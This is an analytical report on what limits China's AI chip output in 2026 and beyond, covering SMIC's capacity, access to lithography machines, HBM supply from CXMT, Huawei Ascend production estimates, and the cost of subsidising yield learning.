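If capacity is scarce, factories should be nearly full and prices should be rising. SMIC's accounts for 2026 show both. *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a utilisation rate of 97.3 percent for the third quarter, up from 93.7 percent in the second. Revenue per wafer was about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, though a change in product mix accounted for some of the increase.

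SMIC has also raised prices for the same products. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". In November, Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026) wrote in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that the increases were taking effect in batches as SMIC agreed them with customers. They expected about half of the fourth quarter's growth to come from higher prices and a better product mix, and the other half from larger shipments.

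However, these accounts mostly describe older processes. SMIC reports its total capacity as 1.12 million 200 mm wafers a month, equivalent to about 496,000 of the 300 mm wafers used elsewhere in these calculations. Advanced capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would be 4 percent of that, and 60,000 would be 12 percent. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reads the results for the first half of the year as evidence about mature nodes only.

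Much of the demand from AI is for supporting parts. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the company's strong third quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). None of these needs a 7 nm process. Demand for phone chips and cheap consumer products is so weak that the Everbright analysts see no basis for raising prices.

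The accounts still help to choose between the capacity estimates. In the third quarter, SMIC sold the equivalent of 3.03 million 200 mm wafers at an average of about $1,008 each, for a total of $3.06 billion. If it had sold 60,000 advanced 300 mm wafers a month at $10,000 each, they would have brought in $1.8 billion of that. Its other wafers would then have averaged only $479 per 200 mm equivalent, less than half the overall average, while market prices were rising. With 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the others would have averaged $848, which is more believable.

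A higher price for advanced wafers, such as the 40 to 50 percent premium reported in 2024, would make 60,000 wafers a month even less plausible. The accounts may leave out some advanced production, since SMIC put $1.3 billion into affiliated companies in the quarter without naming them. But unless those companies are large producers, or SMIC sells its advanced wafers very cheaply, its advanced output is probably closer to 20,000 wafers a month than to 60,000.

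Full factories also make it more expensive to convert older lines to AI chips. Moving an idle scanner costs only the transport and installation, but at 97.3 percent utilisation, SMIC would also have to turn away paying customers. The Everbright analysts report that SMIC is already shifting capacity from phone chips to specialty memory and power-management chips, which earn more. A 7 nm line would have to compete for machines with all of these products.

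SMIC has money but can't easily end the shortage by spending it. At the end of September, it held $13.4 billion in cash and deposits, against $14.9 billion of debt. During the quarter, its total capacity grew by 1.9 percent, or about 9,000 wafers (300 mm) a month, and its capital spending fell from $1.84 billion to $1.09 billion. Equipment spending is uneven, so one quarter doesn't prove that SMIC couldn't get the machines it wanted. Zhao expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

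### Whether money can buy more machines

Chinese companies have already bought a lot of capacity, mostly before the rules stopped them. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's factory network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

Many restrictions applied to particular factories, so a neighbouring company not on the American blacklist could order the machines. Patel and colleagues describe one such company building its plant across the street from PengXinWei. They also found that an automated overhead track connected two of SMIC's buildings, one restricted and the other free to import machines for older chips. The equipment that SMIC received in early 2025 also came through other firms, and CSIS's sources said that two of them had told American sellers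 they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm.

Chinese buyers also benefited from delays between countries. When the United States announced new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often followed months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers paid extra for fast delivery in the meantime. Money bought capacity in these cases, but a stockpile can fill a gap only once, and the machines that SMIC took from other factories are no longer available to move.

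Chinese companies could still buy new scanners in 2026. Low and colleagues wrote in June that the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine from ASML, remained available under Dutch controls. The MATCH Act, which Congress had not passed by early December, would block these sales. According to Patel and colleagues, scanners of this type can make 7 nm chips and probably better ones, if the buyer is willing to ignore or subsidise the low speed and yield. Dutch rules limit which factories may import them, so a buyer who wanted them for AI chips would have to evade the restrictions or use them to free other scanners for that work.

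China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. If each ran at half the output calculated above, a year's imports could support about 99,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. But most of the machines probably went to making older chips and memory, and stricter export controls now block many of the better models. Even so, a few years of imports could matter more than the machines Chinese companies are likely to produce by 2030.

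Domestic suppliers have made the most progress with other types of machine. In a later article on localisation, CSIS estimated that they provide 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment sold in China, though probably mostly for older processes. Etching and deposition machines were among those SMIC lacked in 2024, so spending on domestic suppliers could relieve that shortage if their machines are good enough for a 7 nm process.

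A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called domestic lithography machines "still a blank spot". Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* has since identified a state-owned company, founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, as the producer of the first Chinese immersion scanners. The scanners reportedly reach 7 nm through multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or how accurately they align one layer with the next. SMIC has been running a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025.

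Low and colleagues base their mid-2030s forecast for Chinese immersion scanners on the time ASML took to get from comparable machines to commercial 7 nm production. They note that China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, or slower because its suppliers have less experience and its chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic scanners. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that DUV lithography needs, so even a fully Chinese scanner would depend on imported chemicals.

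A domestic scanner could help before it is good enough for 7 nm. If it can print older chips, a factory can use it to replace an ASML machine and move that machine to making AI chips. Suppose the 20 scanners that China reportedly plans to make in 2027 each do half the work of an ASML one. They could free ten ASML scanners, enough for about 22,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month at half the calculated output. Chinese chipmakers would still have to trust the replacements, and the ASML machines might belong to a different company from the one that needs them.

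New factories also take years to build and equip. Dongguan Guangmao dates from late 2023 and was still preparing for production when Nikkei Asia reported on it in 2026. Once a line starts running, it takes more than six months to produce its first finished chips. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers told Nikkei Asia that a very fast expansion would be difficult with so many restrictions on machines.

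### How steep the supply curve is over one year and five

The table converts wafers into 950-type chips at 20 finished packages per wafer, assuming there is enough memory to complete them. The first two rows use the lower estimate of current capacity. The last two assume that China meets its targets and uses every advanced wafer for AI.

| Situation | Wafers per month for AI | Finished chips per year |
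|---|---|---|
| Phones keep 13,000 of 20,000 wafers | 7,000 | 1.7 million |
| AI gets all 20,000 wafers | 20,000 | 4.8 million |
| China reaches 100,000 wafers | 100,000 | 24 million |
| China reaches 500,000 wafers | 500,000 | 120 million |

Within a year, China can spend money to move from the first row towards the second. Huawei would give up phone sales, which would cost about $1,600 for each finished AI chip at the $100 profit per phone assumed earlier. That is a high cost, but the state could afford it, so the supply curve still slopes upward in this range. Once all the phone wafers have been switched to AI chips, the curve is almost vertical. A buyer who offered twice the price would get only the extra chips from machines already due for installation. If current capacity is 60,000 wafers instead of 20,000, the curve becomes almost vertical at about 14 million chips a year, but the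 turn is just as sharp.

Over five years, China could expand production much more easily. Making 100,000 wafers a month, with 34 immersion exposures each, would take 23 scanners at their full calculated output, or 45 at half that output. China has about 270 ASML scanners capable of 7 nm work, so it could free up that many by making fewer older chips or less memory. It would also have time to construct buildings and develop more of its own etching and deposition machines. Inspection and measurement equipment might hold it back for longer.

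Making half a million wafers a month would take 113 to 227 scanners, or more if N+3 requires extra exposures. At the upper end, AI chips would use most of China's scanners and leave few for memory makers and producers of older chips, some of which AI servers also need. The curve would become steep again well before China reached that output, unless ASML kept selling it scanners or domestic ones arrived sooner than Low and colleagues expect.

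Better yield would raise output over either period. If SMIC halved its defect density, each wafer would give 34 finished 950-type chips instead of 20, and every figure in the last column would rise by 70 percent without any new machines.

Tighter controls could instead reduce the output of the machines China already has. Scanners need regular servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. In 2024, Patel and colleagues argued that requiring a US licence to sell or service any equipment with American content could immediately stop expansion and severely handicap existing Chinese factories within six months.

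## When memory, not logic yield, sets the number of chips

Huawei can't sell a logic die without memory beside it. An Ascend 910C needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The number of finished chips therefore depends on whichever part runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the lesser of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package)

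Suppose Huawei has 2 million memory stacks for a year's production, enough to assemble 250,000 packages. For the figures below, suppose also that each wafer costs $10,000 and holds 80 dies, and that Huawei orders only the logic dies it has memory for.

| Logic yield | HBM stacks | Packaging yield | Logic wafers needed | Cost of those wafers | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 million | 75% | 31,250 | $313 million | 187,500 |
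| 40% | 2 million | 75% | 15,625 | $156 million | 187,500 |
| 20% | 2 million | 90% | 31,250 | $313 million | 225,000 |
| 20% | 4 million | 75% | 62,500 | $625 million | 375,000 |

Doubling the logic yield saves $156 million but adds no chips. Better packaging does add chips, because each failed package wastes eight memory stacks. SMIC could use the 15,625 wafers saved by the higher logic yield for phone chips, or for AI chips that don't need HBM.

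### Two estimates for 2026

Most of the HBM in Chinese AI chips has come from abroad. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of that month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if no package fails.

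They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. For 2026, they forecast about 2 million stacks from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were plentiful.

Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is at least five times what Patel and colleagues expected from domestic memory.

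| Ascend model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree about domestic HBM. The difference comes from the other three rows, which Patel and colleagues either expected to be small or left out. They mentioned slower memory but considered it unsuitable for training leading models or running them at scale.

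Epoch AI's stockpile figure is easy to reproduce. If Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, it had 10.4 million. It made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, those chips used 7.6 million stacks, which leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's figure.

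The smuggling estimate is much weaker, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It starts from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors suspected of supplying China, and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte, which is the normal price rather than the grey-market one. If the distributors charged $45, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and the estimate would fall from 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory to about 27,000. The $15 price would be more plausible if middlemen further along the chain took most of the markup.

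The forecast of 5 million chips would require 26,000 SMIC wafers a month at a 40 percent yield, or 52,000 at 20 percent, before packaging losses. That fits the high estimates of SMIC's capacity but not the low one, which is under 20,000 wafers a month for all products.

On the low estimate, wafers are almost as scarce as memory. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 4,500 wafers a month, at 20 finished packages per wafer. After phone chips, only about 7,000 wafers a month are left for all AI chips, Huawei's and everyone else's. Unlimited HBM would therefore let Huawei make at most 57 percent more 950s, unless it gave up phone chips. The 910Cs would need another 6,400 wafers a month if SMIC made all their dies, though some of the dies probably come from the TSMC stock. So memory probably limits Huawei's HBM chips in 2026, but removing that limit might not lead to anywhere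 near 5 million of them.

### What Huawei gave up in the 950PR

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, which avoid the HBM shortage because Huawei designed them to use other memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT was already mass-producing when 950PR production began. A purported photograph of the chip also shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei, however, calls the memory a proprietary type of HBM and, according to Reuters, has not explained how or where it is made.

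The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as a 910C, but reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's speed. The 950DT has the same logic dies as the 950PR but reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second.

How much this matters depends on the work. While reading a prompt, a stage called prefill, a language model can process many words at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. If the parameters in use fill all 128 gigabytes of memory, reading them once takes 80 milliseconds on a 950PR and 40 on a 910C. That limits each user to 12.5 tokens a second on the 950PR and 25 on the 910C, although either chip can serve many users in the same pass.

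Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT. The split works well for a company that runs models for many users and can buy both chips. But a count of H100-equivalents measures only arithmetic, so it treats the two chips as equal and overstates what the 950PRs can do.

Huawei appears to be planning a similar split for the next generation. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives launch dates of early 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR. If the 960PR also does without HBM, the number Huawei can make will depend on SMIC's wafers and yield and on the supply of ordinary memory.

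### CXMT has a yield problem of its own

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) cited two people who put CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at 20 to 30 percent, and that of SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, at about 70 percent. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

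The report doesn't specify whether the yield refers to single dies or finished stacks. Stacking makes losses compound:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

For a stack of eight layers, a 25 percent yield implies that each layer succeeds 84 percent of the time, and a 70 percent yield implies 96 percent. With twelve layers, the same success rates would give stack yields of about 13 and 59 percent. This would be a good reason for CXMT to start with shorter stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that it will. Small improvements per layer also have a large effect. If CXMT raised the success rate per layer from 84 to 92 percent, the yield of its eight-layer stacks would double.

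Whichever definition the sources used, this yield directly affects the number of AI chips. If memory limits production, raising CXMT's yield from 25 to 70 percent would allow 2.8 times as many chips from the same memory wafers. The same improvement at SMIC would only make the logic dies cheaper. Low memory yield can therefore limit China's output even when SMIC has dies to spare.

### Whether money can expand the memory supply

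Epoch AI's forecast relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, combined with its own assumptions about Huawei's share.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

CXMT started from only 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. A memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the wafers added during 2026 will not be in finished chips until 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM in 2026. If it ignored this delay and CXMT's gradual build-up, its estimate would be nearly a million.

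Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) has a higher figure, about 60,000 wafers a month for HBM. Even if that is right, a late increase would add few chips before 2027.

The small share in the third column is the best reason to think money can help. More than 90 percent of CXMT's wafers go to ordinary memory, so it could make much more HBM without buying more lithography machines. It would have to make less ordinary DRAM, which would be an expensive sacrifice now that prices have risen. Borecraft cites a TrendForce estimate that contract prices rose by about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A state that wants AI chips could pay CXMT to switch.

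CXMT also needs equipment to drill vertical connections through the dies and bond them together. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had not yet installed enough to convert its ordinary lines. They didn't think export controls would stop the company for long, because Japanese firms could still sell the drilling equipment and older bonding machines could do the work of restricted ones more slowly. Chinese packaging companies were also building stacking capacity.

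CXMT doesn't seem to lack funds either. China's third national chip fund invested $2 billion in the company, and in June 2026 *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) predicted that the company's stock market listing would become China's largest by a chip company. But money can't shorten the five months or immediately give engineers the experience to raise yields.

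To expand beyond conversion, CXMT needs new factories with immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* describes a forecast that Chinese-made scanners will remove this constraint on memory after 2028, years earlier than Low and colleagues expect. Under the same forecast, the MATCH Act could prevent expansion for the next couple of years if it passed and worked as intended.

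Chinese firms can also buy more memory by smuggling it. In an extreme case considered by Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as domestic suppliers provide, and its output rises about elevenfold. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or over $120 billion at three times that price. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible. Smaller amounts are easier to hide, so the smuggled supply probably grows with price at first, but beyond some point even large price increases would add little.

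### What the price rises show

Other Chinese chip designers raised their prices along with Huawei in 2026. In September, Reuters cited three people who blamed the cost of HBM. Cambricon's quoted price for its next chip, the 690, had risen by 20 to 30 percent in two months. Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their prices by similar amounts. Cambricon said it had not announced any price rise, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

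Memory may not explain all of the price increase. The 950DT's price rose by at least $6,200, or $43 for each of its 144 gigabytes of memory, which is nearly three times the normal price of HBM. Grey-market HBM prices could have risen that much in two months, but Huawei may also have charged more because buyers had few alternatives.

Since the start of the year, the price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. That is about the same increase as for the 910C, 20,000 yuan or $3,000, even though the 950PR probably contains no HBM. Ordinary memory had also become much more expensive, which could explain part of the 950PR's increase, as could strong demand for any AI chip.

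Higher prices had at least moved chips between customers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 chips, partly by diverting chips it had meant to use itself, so China's total compute rises by less than ByteDance's. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

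These are signs of a limit on quantity, at least in the short run. Export controls are only part of the cause, because memory is scarce worldwide. The American manufacturer Micron expects the shortage to last beyond 2027.

### How logic could become the limit again

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte. For Huawei, this calculation counts only domestic HBM.

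| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined lead | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The first row falls as CXMT adds wafers and improves its yield. The second rises because Nvidia's chips will gain computing power faster than memory. The second row's 2028 figure depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, a future Nvidia chip that Epoch AI assumes will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports gave a figure of one terabyte. If all of Nvidia's chips that year had that much, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would be closer to two than to nine, and it would make fewer chips from the same memory.

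Huawei could follow Nvidia and use more logic per gigabyte of HBM, but it would then need more good dies from SMIC. The next table shows how many logic wafers would be needed each year to match the HBM for a million 950DTs, at 96 gigabytes each, before packaging losses. The middle column uses the defect density assumed earlier, 0.26 per cm², and the last column uses half that.

| 400 mm² dies per 96 GB of HBM | Wafers per month at 35% yield | Wafers per month at 59% yield |
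|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the 950DT | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 7,800 |
| 18 | 30,000 | 17,600 |

With two dies, SMIC could supply the wafers at either yield, so improving the yield would add no compute. Eighteen dies would give nine times as much logic per gigabyte, though Huawei would have to spread them over several packages with less memory in each. At the lower yield, the number of advanced wafers needed would exceed the low estimate of SMIC's entire capacity. At the higher yield, SMIC could make the dies, but they would take up most of that capacity. Logic yield would again determine how much compute Huawei could produce.

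Extra logic is most useful for prefill and other work with a lot of arithmetic per byte. When a chip generates text, memory may already limit its speed, so more logic would mostly sit idle. Huawei would therefore get less than a proportional increase in performance from the additional dies.

Huawei's next chip does not follow this approach. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, but Huawei promises only twice the performance. The HBM in 240,000 of those 950DTs would supply 80,000 960DTs, which would do a third less arithmetic in total than the 950DTs. Each 960DT would have more bandwidth and could hold a larger model, but Huawei would need even more HBM before SMIC's yield became the limit.

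## Whether a state can pay for faster learning

A factory's yield on a chip usually rises with production, because engineers find faults in the early wafers and fix them. A private company can keep doing this only while it can afford the losses on those wafers, but a state could keep paying for unprofitable ones. If so, China can raise its yield by spending more, and part of the money it now loses on faulty chips is an investment in higher yield.

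Whether paying for faster learning is a good investment depends on how fast and how far costs fall, and on whether SMIC's engineers are short of wafers to learn from or of something harder to buy.

### The learning curve

Economists usually describe this kind of learning with a simple formula:

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The first cost is what the first unit cost to make, cumulative output is everything the factory has made since, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is:

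learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.32. If a die costs $700 when the factory has made 100,000, it costs $560 at 200,000 and $448 at 400,000. For each doubling, the factory must make as many dies as it has made so far, so costs fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

In chipmaking, much of the fall in cost comes from rising yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that a factory may throw away as much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output but less than 10 percent later. They cite an OECD estimate that yield accounted for about 80 percent of the cost of one type of memory chip in 1982.

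### What studies of chipmaking found

Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly data on 32 companies that sold DRAM between 1974 and 1992 and found that learning rates averaged 20 percent, ranging from 10 to 27 percent across chip generations. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one. It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

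The companies did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition. If profit margins shrank for reasons outside the model, the estimates would count some of the decline as learning.

A more serious problem for a state that wants to buy yield is that output accumulates over time, so it is hard to tell whether costs fall because the factory has made more chips or because its engineers have had another year to work on the process. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to their model, the average learning rate fell only slightly, to 18 percent. But the rate for one generation, the 1-megabit chip, dropped from 18 percent to 1, and the rate for the next rose from 19 to 32. The average is therefore fairly reliable, but it is a poor guide to how much extra volume would help any particular chip.

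*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yield improves because engineers deliberately work on it, not as a by-product of production volume. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process is lost when the process moves to the main factory. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development plant close to the factory, with the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process also slowed learning on older ones, because it drew engineers away from them.

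The most relevant estimates for SMIC are those of Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, who studied contract chipmakers. Their data come from 17,089 survey responses, in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The learning rate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience:

| Output that counts as experience | Learning rate |
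|---|---|
| The chipmaker's own, on the same process | 4.5% |
| The chipmaker's own, on all processes | 12.4% |
| Also that of foreign chipmakers on the same process | 22.3% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last figure, but it does not apply directly to China's own output. In their model, a wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much experience as one the chipmaker makes itself, but many more wafers are made abroad. If a chipmaker's own output supplies half of its experience, doubling that output raises its total experience by 50 percent and cuts costs by 14 percent, not 22.

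Export controls threaten the foreign half. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that knowledge spreads through equipment makers such as ASML, through customers that order from several factories, and through licences, joint research and hiring. They point out that companies and governments can close these channels. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology.

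These estimates have weaknesses too. The model treats each country as a single chipmaker, and it infers foreign learning largely from the low prices at which latecomers such as China enter a market. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out that Chinese subsidies kept those early prices down, in which case 22 percent would be too high. But a better yield often gives the customer more good dies per wafer at the same price, and their figures, which are based on wafer prices, would miss that learning.

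### What it would cost to reach a competitive price

Suppose SMIC has made 100,000 good 665 mm² dies. Each now costs $700 to make, close to the earlier estimate for an 18 percent yield, but buyers will pay only $200. The state covers the difference until the cost falls to $200.

The cost per die has to fall by a factor of 3.5. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cumulative output has to grow to 3.5^(1 ÷ 0.32), or about 49, times its starting level, so SMIC has to make another 4.8 million dies. Making them costs a total of $1.34 billion, allowing for the falling cost of each die, and selling them at $200 each brings in $0.96 billion. The state pays the remaining $0.38 billion, which is less than 1 percent of China's third chip fund.

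A small change in the learning rate makes a large difference.

| Learning rate | Output needed, as a multiple of the first 100,000 dies | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | $13.5 billion |
| 12.4% | 700 | $3.2 billion |
| 15% | 210 | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | 49 | $0.38 billion |
| 22.3% | 31 | $0.27 billion |

At a learning rate of 4.5 percent, the lowest estimate from Goldberg and colleagues, SMIC would have to make about 16 trillion dies, so the subsidy would in effect never end.

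The starting output matters just as much, because a given subsidy lowers the cost per die most when the process is new. If SMIC has already made a million of these dies and they still cost $700 each, every doubling takes ten times as many dies, and the subsidy at a 20 percent learning rate is $3.8 billion.

The formula also has the cost falling towards zero, but a wafer holds 80 of these dies, so at $10,000 a wafer, each would cost $125 even if all of them worked. The next table therefore applies the 20 percent fall per doubling only to the part of the cost above $125. The starting cost is still $700 in every row.

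| Cost of a wafer | Die cost if every die works | Further dies needed to reach $200 | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $125 | 56 million | $1.9 billion |
| $12,000 | $150 | 170 million | $4.0 billion |
| $15,000 | $188 | 10 billion | $61 billion |
| $20,000 | $250 | No number is enough | Never ends |

With $10,000 wafers, the subsidy is five times as large as the simple formula gives. With $15,000 wafers, which would match the 50 percent premium reported for SMIC, the goal is practically unattainable. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because experience can also make wafers cheaper, for example by helping a factory run its machines faster.

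But the state may still be able to afford a subsidy that never ends. In the last row, the loss shrinks towards $50 a die. If SMIC made 5 million dies a year, the state would eventually pay a little over $250 million a year, which is small for a priority industry. China would get the dies even though they would not be competitive.

The main difficulty is the number of wafers. Even in the first row, SMIC would have to process 1.3 million, which would take five and a half years at 20,000 a month.

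### TSMC's 7 nm process

TSMC provides the best evidence that DUV lithography need not mean poor yield. Its first 7 nm process, N7, entered volume production in April 2018 without any EUV. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports that three quarters later, N7 had only 0.09 defects per cm². Under the Poisson model, that gives a yield of 55 percent on a 665 mm² die. At $10,000 per wafer, each working die would cost $227.

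TSMC then replaced DUV with EUV on a few layers, in a process called N7+. If multipatterning had been holding back N7's yield, N7+ might have had a clearly higher yield. TSMC (2019) said only that the yields were similar, when N7+ had been in volume production for about half a year and N7 for a year and a half.

TSMC credits some of this success to volume. Its *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) reports that the company made its billionth good 7 nm die in July 2020, just over two years after production started. By then it had made more than 100 products for dozens of customers and had fitted its machines with sensors to collect data on every step. McGuire estimates that China makes over 50 million 7 nm phone chips a year. At that rate, making a billion would take up to 20 years.

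TSMC could also buy any machine it wanted and had help from the suppliers' engineers. Its N7 process therefore shows what DUV machines can do in good conditions, which SMIC doesn't have.

N7 is also a better precedent for N+2 than for N+3, because double patterning was enough for N7's finest wires, which repeat every 40 nm, while N+3 needs quadruple patterning. TSMC didn't take DUV that far and used EUV for its next major process, at 5 nm. Cadence, a chip-design software company, reported on a TSMC presentation and described that process as "not manufacturable by immersion". With EUV, it needed 30 percent fewer masks than N7.

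### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel had money, experienced engineers and unrestricted access to equipment, but its 10 nm process, also made without EUV, ran years late. The first chips were due in 2016. In April 2018, Intel postponed volume production again, to 2019, as it reported quarterly revenue of $16.1 billion and profit of $4.5 billion (Engadget, 2018).

Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* attributed the delay to defects from multipatterning. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said yields were improving, but "the rate of improvement is slower than we anticipated". The supercomputing site TOP500 reported that Intel did sell a few 10 nm laptop chips, but with the graphics section switched off, apparently because of manufacturing problems. Later in 2018, Intel said that computers with 10 nm chips would not ship in volume until the second half of 2019,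 and HotHardware's *PCs Using Intel's Delayed 10nm Chips Won't Ship Until Late 2019* (2018) expected them for the holiday season.

A supporter of subsidies could reply that Intel never tried paying to learn faster. Shilov (2018) reported in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* that the company held back mass production because of the cost. A state could have told Intel to proceed and covered that cost.

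That is a fair objection, but more wafers might not have helped much. Krzanich said that Intel already understood the yield problems and had worked out improvements, but needed time to put them into production and test them. The process did eventually work, so Intel's experience is evidence of a long delay rather than a permanent barrier. Still, three years is a long time in AI, and SMIC has fewer of the tools that Intel had.

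SMIC has also made at least one of the same design choices as Intel. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3, like Intel's 10 nm process, fits three of its lowest vertical wires into the space of two transistor gates. TSMC's N6 has one wire for each gate. The tighter layout gives designers more freedom to route signals but complicates the patterning.

### What money can buy

A state can pay for wafers and pay SMIC to be patient. It can also hire engineers, which may help more if Hatch and Mowery are right. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the manufacturing process. CXMT still has poor HBM yields, but it has become a serious producer of ordinary memory.

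A state can also pay for development plants. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's own factories to help it test and improve processes, and say that Huawei and SMIC will work together on yield. Hatch and Mowery recommend giving the development plant and the main factory the same equipment, which may be harder because SMIC has had to equip its lines with whatever machines it could get.

Inspection and measurement tools are a bigger problem. Engineers learn little from a wafer unless they can find out which of its hundreds of processing steps caused a defect. CSIS's sources said SMIC was short of these tools, and running more wafers does not make up for the shortage. China is spending on alternatives. Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, and SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. But the first versions of such tools will have faults, and engineers will have to learn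 to tell whether an apparent defect is real or a measurement error.

Support from foreign suppliers is also difficult to replace. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chipmaking machines are hard to transport, install and maintain. A supplier's engineers carry experience from one customer to the next, so a factory without them has to solve problems that other factories solved years ago.

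China also cannot buy a process with fewer steps while it has no EUV. Cutress says one EUV step typically replaces four DUV steps. Learning can reduce the defects from each extra step. In the earlier example, 30 extra steps ruined 26 percent of 665 mm² dies. If SMIC halved the defects from each step, those steps would still ruin 14 percent.

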